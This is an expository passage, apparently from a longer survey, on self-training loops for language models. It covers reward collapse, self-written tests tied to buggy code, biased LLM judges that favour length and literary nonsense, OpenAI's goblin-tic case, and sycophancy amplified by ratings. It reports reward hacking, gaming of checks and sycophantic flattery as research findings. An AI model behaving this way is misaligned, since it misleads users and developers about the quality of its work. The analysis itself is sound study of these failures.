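| Answer key | 80.5% | 84.8% | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Answer key and checks on the reasoning | 80.5% | 84.2% | 88.2% | 91.0% |

The vote did nearly as well as the key, probably because the model was already right so often that both selected mostly the same solutions. Zhang reports differences of one or two points between repeated evaluations, so the gap between the vote and the key means little. The reasoning checks' lead after five rounds is larger than those differences.

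Zhang calls the rejected solutions lucky guesses, but some of them probably weren't. The software matches quantities by name, so it may flag a sound solution in which the number of apples falls from 50 to 20 over several steps. It also misses errors, because a solution passes the arithmetic check if 80% of the steps the software can read are correct, or if it can't read any of them. The experiment had no condition that discarded a third of the right answers at random, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from better reasoning and how much from stricter selection of some other kind. The approach also depends on steps that software can recalculate, and an argument in a history essay usually has none.

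Incomplete tests cause a similar problem in programming. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts a list, and none of the tests contains a repeated number. At first, 70% of its programs fail, 6% are correct, and 24% pass but delete repeated entries. Training on the passing programs keeps the ratio of buggy to correct programs at four to one, so once nearly all of the model's programs pass, about 80% have the bug and 20% are correct. The model is more useful because it writes correct programs more often, but the share of programs with the hidden bug has also more than tripled.

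The risk is greater if the model writes the tests. Chen and colleagues describe research showing that such tests can be tied to the incorrect code they were written with. If a model calculates that the coat costs $100, it might write a program that returns 100 and a test that expects 100. The computer does run the program, but the expected result still comes from the model, so the test is not an outside check.

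Training on answers that pass a check can also change traits the check doesn't score. If half of a model's right solutions use long bulleted lists but few of its wrong ones do, training on the right ones makes such lists more common. Variety can decline in the same way. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, cites work by Wu and others in which repeated training raised accuracy while answers became less varied and performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem got worse.

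### A collapse despite a working check

Lin also found that training can fail even when the reward is a real test of correctness. Qwen2.5-7B wrote solutions to competitive programming problems and received a reward of 1 for a program that worked and 0 for one that didn't. Its success rate rose from 25% to 81% in about 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. This result comes from a single run, but shorter runs with models of two sizes repeatedly showed a similar rise and fall.

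A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't help. Lin ran three consecutive 50-step periods, each starting from the model the previous one produced. Without a penalty, the success rates at the end of the three periods were 6%, 75% and 22%. With a fixed penalty they were 7%, 10% and 8%, and with an increasing penalty they were 0%, 6% and 0%. Lin suggests that the penalty tied each new period to an already damaged model.

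Lin attributes the decline to over-optimisation, in which training first strengthens useful skills, then narrows the model around fragile patterns that earned rewards. The data and goal stayed the same, so a change of task can't explain the decline. Chen and colleagues conclude from this work that the dynamics of optimisation alone can make self-training fail, without a faulty reward.

But the training method seems to matter. Lin used REINFORCE, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. In a longer series of ten 20-step periods, the average final success rate rose from 12% to 21% after a switch to GRPO, a common method that scales each reward relative to those of other answers to the same question. Success still fell by about 17 points from the peak to the end of each period. *What Broke & Why* describes another late collapse, in which a run is stable for about 80 steps and then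 fails because the learning rate stays high while the model's answers lose variety. Its remedy is to lower the learning rate as training proceeds. In the experiments of Shafayat and colleagues, a model trained on an answer key kept improving on the same problems on which majority voting collapsed. Training with a real check can therefore be unstable, but this evidence doesn't show that it generally collapses.

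The two collapses would also look very different to a developer. In the majority-vote loop, the reward jumped while the model became useless, so the training record alone looked like success. In Lin's experiment, the success rate on the tests fell along with the model's ability, so a developer could notice the collapse, stop training, and return to an earlier version. When Lin restarted training for 20 steps from the version saved at step 50, the model ended with a success rate of 81%, but when he restarted from step 150, it ended at zero.

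An outside check can provide this warning even if the loop doesn't train on it. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems with their answers and used them to decide when to stop the majority-vote loop. This preserved almost all of the model's best performance on the other tests.

### The same task with and without its check

The clearest way to test what protects a loop is to change only the reward. Zhou did this in school mathematics by replacing the judge's verdicts with exact comparisons to the answer key, while keeping the problems and training method the same. With the judge's verdicts, the approval rate rose by 14 points and accuracy didn't change. Accuracy rose by 3 points with the key, and the gap between approval and accuracy moved by less than 1 point. This shows that the inflation in the approval rate came from the reward.

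Zhou also had Qwen3-1.7B judge its own programs for 120 recent programming problems by reading them. About 30% of the programs passed hidden tests, but the model approved 44.5% of those that failed. Zhou then let the judge choose from up to 16 programs per problem, without any training. As the number of candidates grew from 1 to 16, the gap between the judge's approval rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 points, while the true pass rate only rose from 27% to 29%. If a loop trained on these choices, about 70% of the programs it learned from would be wrong, even though a computer could have tested them all.

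The subject still matters because it determines whether an outside check is possible and how easily a model can check its own work, which is why self-judging worked on number puzzles. The model's skill in the subject matters too, since a majority vote can temporarily replace an answer key if the most common answer is usually right. But a loop isn't protected just because it trains on mathematics or programming. To assess the risk, a developer has to know what computed the reward and which errors it could have let through.

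## Writing and other matters of taste

Zhou could measure how much a judge had inflated a model's scores in school mathematics because an answer key existed. Nobody can write such a key for eulogies, because a eulogy's quality depends on the people who hear it.

### What goes missing with the answer key

In mathematics, checking against an answer key can make a wrong answer less likely even if the model gives it most of the time. Writing has no such key, so a low reward only means that the judge scored another draft higher. Suppose a model ends nine in ten of its eulogies with a line about the stars. If the line doesn't affect the judge's scores, training doesn't discourage it and the habit stays. If the line raises the scores slightly, training gradually eliminates eulogies that end differently.

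Majority voting works when software can count matching answers, such as six of ten solutions that end in $100. It fails for eulogies because no two 300-word drafts will be identical, so each would get one vote. A developer can use a cruder measure, such as overlap with a text that a person wrote. ROUGE-L, a standard measure for summaries, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. A poor summary that copies phrases can therefore score higher than a good one in fresh words.

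Knowing when to stop training is also harder. Shafayat and colleagues used a few held-out problems with known answers to end the majority-vote loop before it collapsed. For eulogies, a developer has to pay people to read samples from each stage, or have another model judge them.

The last difficulty is that a request for a story has thousands of acceptable answers, and a model can drift among them without writing a bad one. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of a model's stories and becomes twice as common with each new version. After five versions it appears in 32% of them, though any single story may still be fine. To show with reasonable confidence that the rate had risen from 1% to 1.5%, a developer would have to compare about 4,000 stories from each version. Software can do that in seconds, but somebody must first think to count that phrase.

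### Bias where no answer is correct

A bias needs a stated standard, and without correct answers the obvious candidate is the judgement of the readers for whom the text is meant. A developer can show pairs of similar texts to the judge and to those readers, and compute

bias toward a feature = share of pairs in which the judge picks the text with the feature − share in which readers pick it

If readers choose the story with the hopeful ending half the time and the judge chooses it 70% of the time, the judge's bias toward hopeful endings is 20 percentage points.

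How biased a model's taste appears depends on which readers judge it. *Technologies of Literature*, an essay on reading and literary judgement, discusses a 2024 article whose title stated that people rate AI-generated poetry more favourably than human poetry. The raters were not experts, and they scored the poems on preset categories such as atmosphere and emotional quality. The AI poems imitated a few canonical poets. A model that learned these raters' taste would be unbiased by their standard but might be badly biased by a poetry editor's. A developer therefore has to choose the readers before measuring bias.

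Another standard is the range of what a model writes. If p is the share of a model's stories that use a given plot, then

effective number of plots = 1 / (sum of p² over all plots)

Ten equally common plots give an effective number of 10. If one plot accounts for 60% of the stories and the other nine share the rest equally, the effective number falls to about 2.6, although all ten still occur. Random words would have the most range, so more range isn't always better, and the comparison should be with people who write from the same prompts.

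The easiest standard to apply is drift from the starting model. Developers give the old and new versions the same prompts and count how often a feature appears in each version's answers. This needs no readers, but it treats the starting model as unbiased and counts improvements as drift. It works best for choosing which changes to show to readers.

These standards can conflict. A loop might make readers like each story a little more while making the stories more alike. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether one person reads one story or a million people each read a different one.

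### Self-rewarding in 2024

The best-known experiment with a self-judging loop on open-ended requests is now mainly of historical interest, but its design shows where outside judgement can enter a loop. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started from Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 requests with answers that people had written. They added 1,630 examples of how to score an answer, and kept an example only if the order of its scores agreed with a human ranking. The loop then ran as follows:

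1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests in the style of the human ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 5. It does this three times, and the loop uses the average.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one in a DPO pair and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. If their scores are equal, the pair is dropped from the data.
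5. DPO trains the model on the pairs, and the updated model returns to the start.

The researchers ran the training loop twice, with 3,964 pairs the first time and 6,942 the second. To measure progress, they had GPT-4 compare the models' answers to AlpacaEval requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model. They also tested how often each model ranked pairs of human-written answers in the same order as people had.

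| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length (start = 1) | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 9.94% | 1.0 | 78.7% |
| After one round | 15.38% | 1.4 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.44% | 2.3 | 81.7% |

The last column is evidence against the simplest version of the worry about such loops, that a model's verdicts get worse when it trains on them. After this training, the model's judgement moved slightly closer to people's, though not every measure of judging improved in the second round.

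The growth in length is harder to assess. The human-written scoring instructions may be partly responsible. An answer earns the fourth of five points if it addresses the question "directly and comprehensively". The fifth point requires an answer without irrelevant material, which should favour brevity, but a judge may find it easier to spot a missing topic than a superfluous paragraph. The wording of such instructions matters a great deal. An early version of the model agreed with human rankings in 65.1% of pairs when it used the researchers' instructions, but in only 26.6% when it used another published set.

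Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that answer length may have contributed to the higher win rates and that they had not studied reward hacking. To check the results against human judgement, they compared each model's answers to 50 requests with a baseline model's, without knowing which was which. The later models won by larger margins. This supports GPT-4's verdicts, though the sample was small and the raters were the researchers.

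Every 200 steps, a separate model, Claude 2, compared the current answers with earlier ones, and the researchers used these comparisons to decide when to end the round. This partly replaced the missing test set, so the results don't show what would have happened if the judgments of the model being trained had also decided when to stop.

The loop achieved little on tasks with right answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues note that their requests included little mathematics, and suggest that the training mainly taught the model to make better use of what it already knew.

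### SERL and the case for self-judging

Self-examining reinforcement learning (SERL), a newer method introduced in 2025 and revised in 2026, is better evidence that self-judging can improve open-ended work. A model writes several answers to one request and then compares them in pairs. Each answer's reward depends on how it fares against the others, as in the Copeland voting method, which ranks candidates by their head-to-head results. This works even though no two texts match exactly. The model also gets a reward for judging when its verdicts are consistent with one another.

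The developers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on summaries, story continuations and general questions. GPT-4o compared the trained model's stories and summaries with those of other models, judging each pair in both orders. If the two verdicts disagreed, the pair counted as a tie.

| Task | Measure | Original model | After training | Change in average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story continuations | Win rate against the original model | 50% (by definition) | 61.5% | +21% |
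| Summaries | Win rate against the original model | 50% (by definition) | 62.8% | +12% |
| General questions | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 55.1% | 69.9% | −3% |
| General questions | The same, corrected for length | 52.4% | 59.9% | −3% |

These gains took only 48 training steps. On stories, the trained model won 46.7% of comparisons with Qwen3-32B, a model from the same family with four times as many weights.

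The developers also removed parts of the method one at a time, and in two of these tests a bias grew inside the loop. Without a correction for the order of the answers, the judge developed a preference for the second one. Without a limit on length, the average summary grew past 1,000 tokens within a few rounds, whereas with the limit it stayed at around 600. Self-judging improved the model's measured performance in a loop that already corrected for these two biases, so it would be a mistake to expect the same from a loop without those corrections.

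Removing the reward for consistent verdicts also made the results worse. The model trained without it won about 45% of comparisons against the full version on stories and summaries. This suggests that consistency carries some information about quality, at least for this model. But consistency doesn't guarantee good judgement, since a judge that always picks the longer text is perfectly consistent.

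A reward that makes a model more confident in the answers it already favours had worked in mathematics but gave uneven results on these tasks. SERL's developers think it conflicts with the variety that creative answers need. On summaries, a model trained on ROUGE-L overlap with human references did markedly worse than the self-judging one. ROUGE-L doesn't depend on the model's judgments, but it measures the wrong thing, so an outside measure can be a worse guide than those judgments.

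### When another model keeps the score

GPT models judged the comparisons behind the win rates in both experiments, with GPT-4o judging Qwen3-8B's. This rules out the simplest failure, in which a model gives its own work higher scores but nothing else changes.

It does not rule out a preference the two judges share, such as the excessive preference for long answers that Mikhailov and colleagues found in most judges. Suppose the judge inside a loop and the judge outside it both pick the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time. A loop that only lengthens answers will then raise the outside win rate from 50% to 65%, and a developer will read this as progress. SERL's gains on stories and summaries are smaller than this 15-point rise, and they came with longer texts.

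Correcting for length cuts SERL's gain on general questions from 14.8 points to 7.5, which is still substantial. It isn't clear what the correction removed, because the answers had become slightly shorter on average. The model may have written longer answers to some requests and shorter ones to others.

SERL compared GPT-4o's verdicts on summaries with GPT-4 Turbo's and found them very similar. This makes it less likely that the verdicts reflect a quirk of one model. But both judges come from the same company and may well have learned similar preferences, so their agreement is weak evidence of what readers would choose.

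In one of the story results, GPT-4o preferred Qwen3-8B's stories to those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much better-known commercial model, in 81.3% of comparisons before any self-training. It also preferred them to its own stories in 63.5%, so self-preference can't explain the result. After training, these figures rose to 91.0% and 73.7%. Readers might agree that the small model tells better stories, or the loop might have trained it to score better with a judge that has unusual taste. No readers took part in those comparisons, so we can't tell which.

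### How well models judge prose

Whether a loop can safely rely on a model's taste depends on how good that taste is. The evidence is thinner than for mathematics, and some of it is encouraging. In *What is Good?* (2026), Moëll had a DeepSeek reasoning model sort 30 texts into six tiers of quality, from canonical literature down to anonymous forum posts. Over five repetitions, it put 79.3% of them in the right tier, compared with about 17% expected from random guessing. In its reasoning, the model consistently gave craft, depth and a distinctive voice more weight than correctness.

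A model that can tell a famous novel from a forum post may still be unable to choose between two of its own drafts, which would usually fall in the same tier. It may also have recognised some of the texts. One was the opening of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which probably appears in the training data many times, together with praise for the book. Moëll tested for this with unfamiliar passages in matching styles, and the results suggest that recognition may raise the scores. But the unfamiliar passages may also have been worse, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

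Other researchers have found larger problems. Haim, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used 997 stories by paid volunteers in *Forma mentis networks predict creativity ratings of short texts*. The volunteers each had four minutes to write four to six sentences around three given words, and four people rated each story's creativity from 1 to 5. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 write stories from the same words, then had each model rate the human stories and its own.

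GPT-3.5 rated its own stories much higher than the human-written ones. It never gave its own stories a 1 or a 2, and most often gave them a 4. Sonnet 3.7 also preferred its own stories, but by a smaller margin. Nobody collected human ratings of the models' stories, so some of this preference may be deserved, especially since the human writers worked under time pressure.

In the cleaner comparison, on stories written by people, GPT-3.5's ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with people's ratings and Sonnet 3.7's had only 0.16, although Sonnet is newer and more capable. Haim and colleagues had expected the opposite. They also found that a story's emotional content predicted the models' ratings of their own stories better than the way the story linked its concepts. Both models are now old, and the result may not hold for current ones, but it shows that a more capable model's taste need not be closer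 to people's.

The human raters differed considerably from one another, while four "raters" that were really the same model gave almost identical distributions of scores. If four people make independent errors, averaging their scores halves the typical error. When a loop averages four verdicts from one model, it removes only the random part of the error and leaves any shared bias unchanged. Similarly, *SAGE* (2026), a system that evaluates literature in several rounds of checking, reached more than 94% agreement between evaluations, but GPT-5-mini made all of them. The figure therefore measures one model's consistency and doesn't show whether readers would agree.

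### High marks for nonsense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested whether models can tell literary writing from text that only sounds literary. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP news report published in The Star, describes the experiment. Heilig began with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He then made increasingly far-fetched versions by adding words from categories such as bodily references, film noir atmosphere and technical jargon. OpenAI's models rated each version out of 10 for literary quality.

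The most extreme versions made almost no sense. One contained the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The models consistently rated such nonsense above plainer text, even when they reasoned before answering. Heilig found this in models from GPT-5, released in August 2025, through GPT-5.4, so several rounds of updates had not removed it.

The result is hard to explain by the preference for familiar text that Wataoka and colleagues found, because almost any language model should assign a low probability to a string of unrelated rare words. The judges probably respond to features common in ambitious prose, such as rare words and startling images, regardless of whether the sentence means anything. If so, a judge's preferences can pull a model toward text it would otherwise seldom write, and comparing those preferences with the model's existing habits would not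 reveal the danger in advance.

A model trained in a loop on these ratings could easily raise its scores by adding rare words, a small change it can make in any sentence. Finding a better plot is difficult. Heilig warns that such effects could pass through several generations as companies increasingly use models to judge each other's work. His experiment measures the judges' taste, but it doesn't show how closely a real training process would follow that taste.

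The finding calls for caution, partly because the research had not been peer reviewed at the time of the report. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge who was not involved, doubts that people are so different from the models, and some human readers may well admire an obscure sentence too. A loop could still do more damage than a gullible reader, because it would apply the same mistaken preference to thousands of texts and train on the results. Heilig also noticed that GPT began to call some of his phrases a "literary experiment" after he published an earlier version of the test. He suspects that OpenAI had adjusted the model. If he is right, a model can learn to recognise a published test without acquiring better taste.

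A judge's criteria can also change with who it thinks wrote the text. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, had 556 people and 13 models judge passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident in many styles, as well as versions by GPT-4. Judges reversed their criteria depending on which author the label named, so the same quality could count for a passage or against it. The models did this more than the people. Self-training loops don't usually tell the judge who wrote a text, so labels will rarely affect them. But a judge whose criteria change so easily is not measuring a stable property of the writing, and its explanations are a poor guide to what a loop would reward.

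### Good stories that resemble each other

Even a judge with excellent taste can reduce variety, because it usually scores one text at a time or compares two answers to the same request. Such a score doesn't depend on how many similar stories the model has already written. Suppose a model uses two plots equally often, and a judge gives stories an average score of 8.1 if they use the first plot and 8.0 if they use the second. Under the update from He and colleagues' analysis, with β = 0.1, the first plot's share rises to 73%, 88% and then 95% over three rounds. The average score improves by less than a twentieth of a point, while the effective number of plots falls from 2 to 1.1.

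In mathematics, a similar concentration on the right answer would be a success, because nothing is lost when the model reliably gives $96 for the coat problem and drops the rarer answer. But some readers may want the rarer choice in writing. If 60% of readers like spare prose and 40% like ornate prose, a loop that always rewards the majority's choice will end with a model that writes only spare prose, and two readers in five will be worse off. This harm occurs even though the judge has made no error by the standard of the average reader, because the loop turns a preference that varies between people into a single ranking.

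*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (Massaro, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that text written by language models has a recognisable "feel" and covers a much narrower range of meanings than human writing. This finding is about model-written text in general, and self-training is only one possible cause. Models also learn from human preferences and from instructions to sound like an assistant, and both could narrow their writing without a self-training loop.

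If several developers use the same model as a judge, their models may also become more alike. In the simpler system that Yi and colleagues analysed, a fixed judge draws any model toward the judge's own estimate. By analogy, two models with different styles could converge on the style that their shared judge rates highest. A developer who measured only the range of one model's output would miss this convergence, because each model could keep some variety while the differences between the models disappeared.

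### How the goblins spread

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a verbal habit that grew over several generations of the company's models. Starting with GPT-5.1, they used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors more and more often. No single use was an error, and OpenAI says one little goblin in an answer could even be charming.

OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, when it was checking GPT-5.1 for verbal tics after users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included in the check. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. These figures did not seem especially alarming at the time.

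The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and the company looked at where the creatures appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to be a playful mentor and undercut pretension with humorous language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

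The instructions explained some of this. To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI used its coding system, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward that developers had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

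Training applied that reward only under the Nerdy instructions, but as creature words became more common in Nerdy samples, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. The formulas for separate questions leave out this kind of spread through shared weights.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could make the tic more common. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain the tic, so the model produces it more often during reinforcement learning. Developers then reuse some of these answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model even more likely to produce it. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were justified.

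OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. The company also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions.

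The case is good evidence that a slight preference in a reward can grow into a visible habit, spread beyond the setting that rewarded it, and enter the data for a later model. It is weaker evidence about self-judging, because OpenAI does not describe the reward as the model's own judgment or explain how it was calculated. OpenAI also gives no figure for how much of the increase came from reused outputs. GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins are consistent with it having learned the habit from its fine-tuning data, but the faulty reward may also have influenced its training directly.

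Comparison with earlier models exposed the problem. Neither an answer key nor a reader who saw one answer at a time could have done so. OpenAI also had some luck, because "goblin" is rare in ordinary answers and easy to count. If a model increasingly ended on a hopeful note, or described every illness as a journey, there would be no single word to search for, and each reader might find the choice reasonable.

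Filtering by words has a similar limit. It can remove mentions of goblins from training data, but it may miss a bias that isn't visible in any single example. Cho, Kim and colleagues found in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) that social biases can pass between models through harmless-looking text, and that the effects were largest in creative writing.

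## Advice and value judgements

Most advice contains some claims that an outside check can settle. Suppose a user tells a chat assistant that she has $9,000 in savings, spends $3,000 a month, and has a manager who belittles her. She wants to resign this week and open a pottery studio, and she asks whether she should.

### The parts a check can reach

Simple arithmetic shows that her savings would last three months. Her contract sets her notice period, and local law determines whether people who resign can claim unemployment benefit. Software or a lawyer could check a reply on these points, but neither could determine how much three months without income should weigh against another year of misery, or whether to mention the risk in the first sentence or the last. Forecasts fall in between. Whether the studio will cover its rent is a question of fact, but nobody will know the answer for a year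 or more.

Feedback on the rest of the reply is poor. The user may never report what happened, and if she does, she has tried only one of her two options. Chance also affects the outcome. If sound advice turns out well 60% of the time and poor advice 50% of the time, a developer would need to follow nearly 400 people given each kind of advice to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Ratings given straight after a conversation are easy to collect, but they measure how the advice felt. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports on Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude. In rare cases, these undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, and those people at first rated them positively.

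Checking the arithmetic therefore only partly protects a training loop. Once every draft says the savings will last three months, every draft earns the same marks for it, so the ranking depends entirely on the parts nobody can check.

### Sycophancy in personal advice

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. On factual questions, researchers can measure it by counting how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Measuring it in advice requires a different standard, and the choice of standard affects what a study can show.

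One option is to compare models with people, as *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did for eight models on 3,027 requests for personal advice. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of their replies, compared with 22% for human advisers, and accepted the premise of the question in 90%, compared with 60% for the humans. In a post from a separate set, the writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish on a tree branch. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", whereas a human replied that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home.

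In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models affirmed the poster's actions in 51% of cases on average. These votes don't establish what is morally right, and the researchers note that the human answers in their study probably reflect prevailing American norms.

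Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, avoided this problem by comparing each model with itself. They showed seven models 200 posts from the same forum, once as an account of someone else's behaviour and once as the user's own message. When a model judged the poster to be in the wrong in the first version, it withheld that judgement from the user in the second in 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama 3.3 70B) of cases. The opposite change was rare. Claude never made it, and Llama made it in 4.0% of cases. Adding the user's emotional state widened the gap for most models, and loneliness and distress had the largest effects.

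Sycophancy also varies with the topic. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier on conversations where people had asked Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### Whether a judge would notice

Li and colleagues' results offer some hope for self-judging. The models often recognised bad behaviour that they didn't mention to the user, so a model might judge advice better than it gives it, much as a model could check an answer to the number puzzles more easily than find one. But Li and colleagues had the models judge the behaviour itself, whereas a judge in a training loop usually reads the user's message and scores a reply to it. In that setting, the same tact that softens a model's advice could also lead it to reward soft advice.

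What the judge knows about the user may also affect its judgements. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim or self-assessment that calls for correction. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message increased such agreement in all 14 models tested, by an average of 7 percentage points. Hiding these profiles from the judge could help if it reacts to them as an adviser does, but the study didn't test this.

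Judge models also differ in what they label sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three models grade the same 28,402 responses for inappropriate agreement. They flagged 42.1%, 32.2% and 30.6% of the responses, and each pair agreed on only 71% to 78%. In Li and colleagues' study, when the posters were presented as strangers, Claude judged 94% of them to be in the wrong, while a small Qwen model judged only 58% that way. Replacing one judge with another may therefore change the moral standard applied in the loop.

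### Three rounds on one question

Suppose the model in training gives the potter two kinds of reply, at first equally often. Encouraging replies tell her to trust herself and resign. Cautious replies suggest she keep the job until she has six months' savings or a few regular customers. Both kinds correctly state that her money will last three months.

The model then scores its own replies out of 5. It gives the encouraging ones 0.2 points more on average because they sound warmer. With β = 0.4, the update from He and colleagues' analysis multiplies the odds of an encouraging reply by e^(0.2/0.4), or about 1.65, each round. The middle column below shows a judge whose preference grows by half each round, which could happen because training also changes the judge.

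| Share of encouraging replies | Judge always favours them by 0.2 | Judge's preference grows | Judge favours caution by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Round 1 | 62% | 62% | 38% |
| Round 2 | 73% | 78% | 27% |
| Round 3 | 82% | 91% | 18% |

The last column shows that the same loop can reduce sycophancy if the judge slightly prefers candour. Whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on which way the judge leans, and no answer key can correct that preference.

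As cautious replies become rarer, the judge also has fewer chances to choose one. If the loop samples four replies per question, the chance that all four are encouraging rises from about 6% to about 45% over three rounds with the constant preference.

Testing the checkable claims would not reveal the model's habit of encouragement, because the arithmetic stays right throughout. Some people in her position should leave, so encouragement is not always bad advice. It becomes a problem when the model gives the same encouragement to someone with two weeks' savings and three children, which could happen because the same weights produce both answers.

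No experiment appears to have trained a model for many rounds on its own verdicts about personal advice and then compared the advice with an independent standard. In Roe and colleagues' trait experiments, sycophancy grew in some runs with advice prompts, but those runs had no judge. The table therefore only illustrates how a small preference could compound, and real models may not behave this way.

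### Loops that learn from human ratings

Most research on how training affects sycophancy concerns a different loop, in which the reward is based on people's preferences, not on the assistant's evaluation of its own answers. Developers usually train a reward model to predict people's preferences, then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) For a given prompt, let p be the original probability that the model agrees with the user. If training reaches the optimum, then

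change in p = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over the answers that agree with the user, m₀ is the average over those that don't, and Z is the average over all answers. A larger β means stronger training. Agreement grows whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. If m₁ is 1.2 and m₀ is 1, the rate of agreement rises by about 4.5 percentage points for a model that agrees half the time, but by only 0.4 points for one that agrees 2% of the time. Training therefore has the greatest effect where the model is undecided, and models are probably often undecided when giving advice.

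A reward learned from raters who usually prefer agreement doesn't always favour it, because strong preferences count for more than weak ones. Suppose agreeing answers win 55% of the votes in nine out of ten comparisons but only 1% in the tenth. The average log-odds then favour correction.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user expressed a false belief and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others. Human ratings can thus both amplify and reduce sycophancy within the same training run.

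People's preferences look similarly mixed in the data that developers train on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared how much the preferred and rejected answers validated the user in three public collections. The figures show how often the preferred answer validated the user more, minus how often it validated the user less.

| Collection and raters | All comparisons | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
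|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena: users who compare answers to their own requests | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF: paid workers who imagine they wrote the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment: people in five countries, in a study of diverse values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The right-hand column is closest to a user asking for approval of something she shouldn't have done. Shapira and colleagues suspect that ratings favour agreement most when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers. The column is consistent with this, but the collections also differ in their requests, models and instructions. If they are right, a thumbs-up button is an especially poor source of rewards for advice, because the rating comes from the person whose plan the answer should question.

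*Position* (2026) argues that labels that reward affirmation train models to confuse emotional support with endorsement. In the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again.

### Sycophancy before and without ratings

Human ratings can't be the whole explanation, because much of the sycophancy is already there when preference training begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On a test of social sycophancy like the one Cheng, Yu and colleagues used, most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning:

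| Model | Before fine-tuning | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% |

A self-training loop that starts from such a model inherits the habit in both the writer and the judge.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about one of the same models, OLMo 3, in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They challenged its correct answers to factual questions with remarks such as "That's wrong!" and found that the rate at which it switched to a wrong answer rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. In about half of the training pairs, a large Qwen model had written the chosen answer and a small one the rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as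 the small one to give in when challenged.

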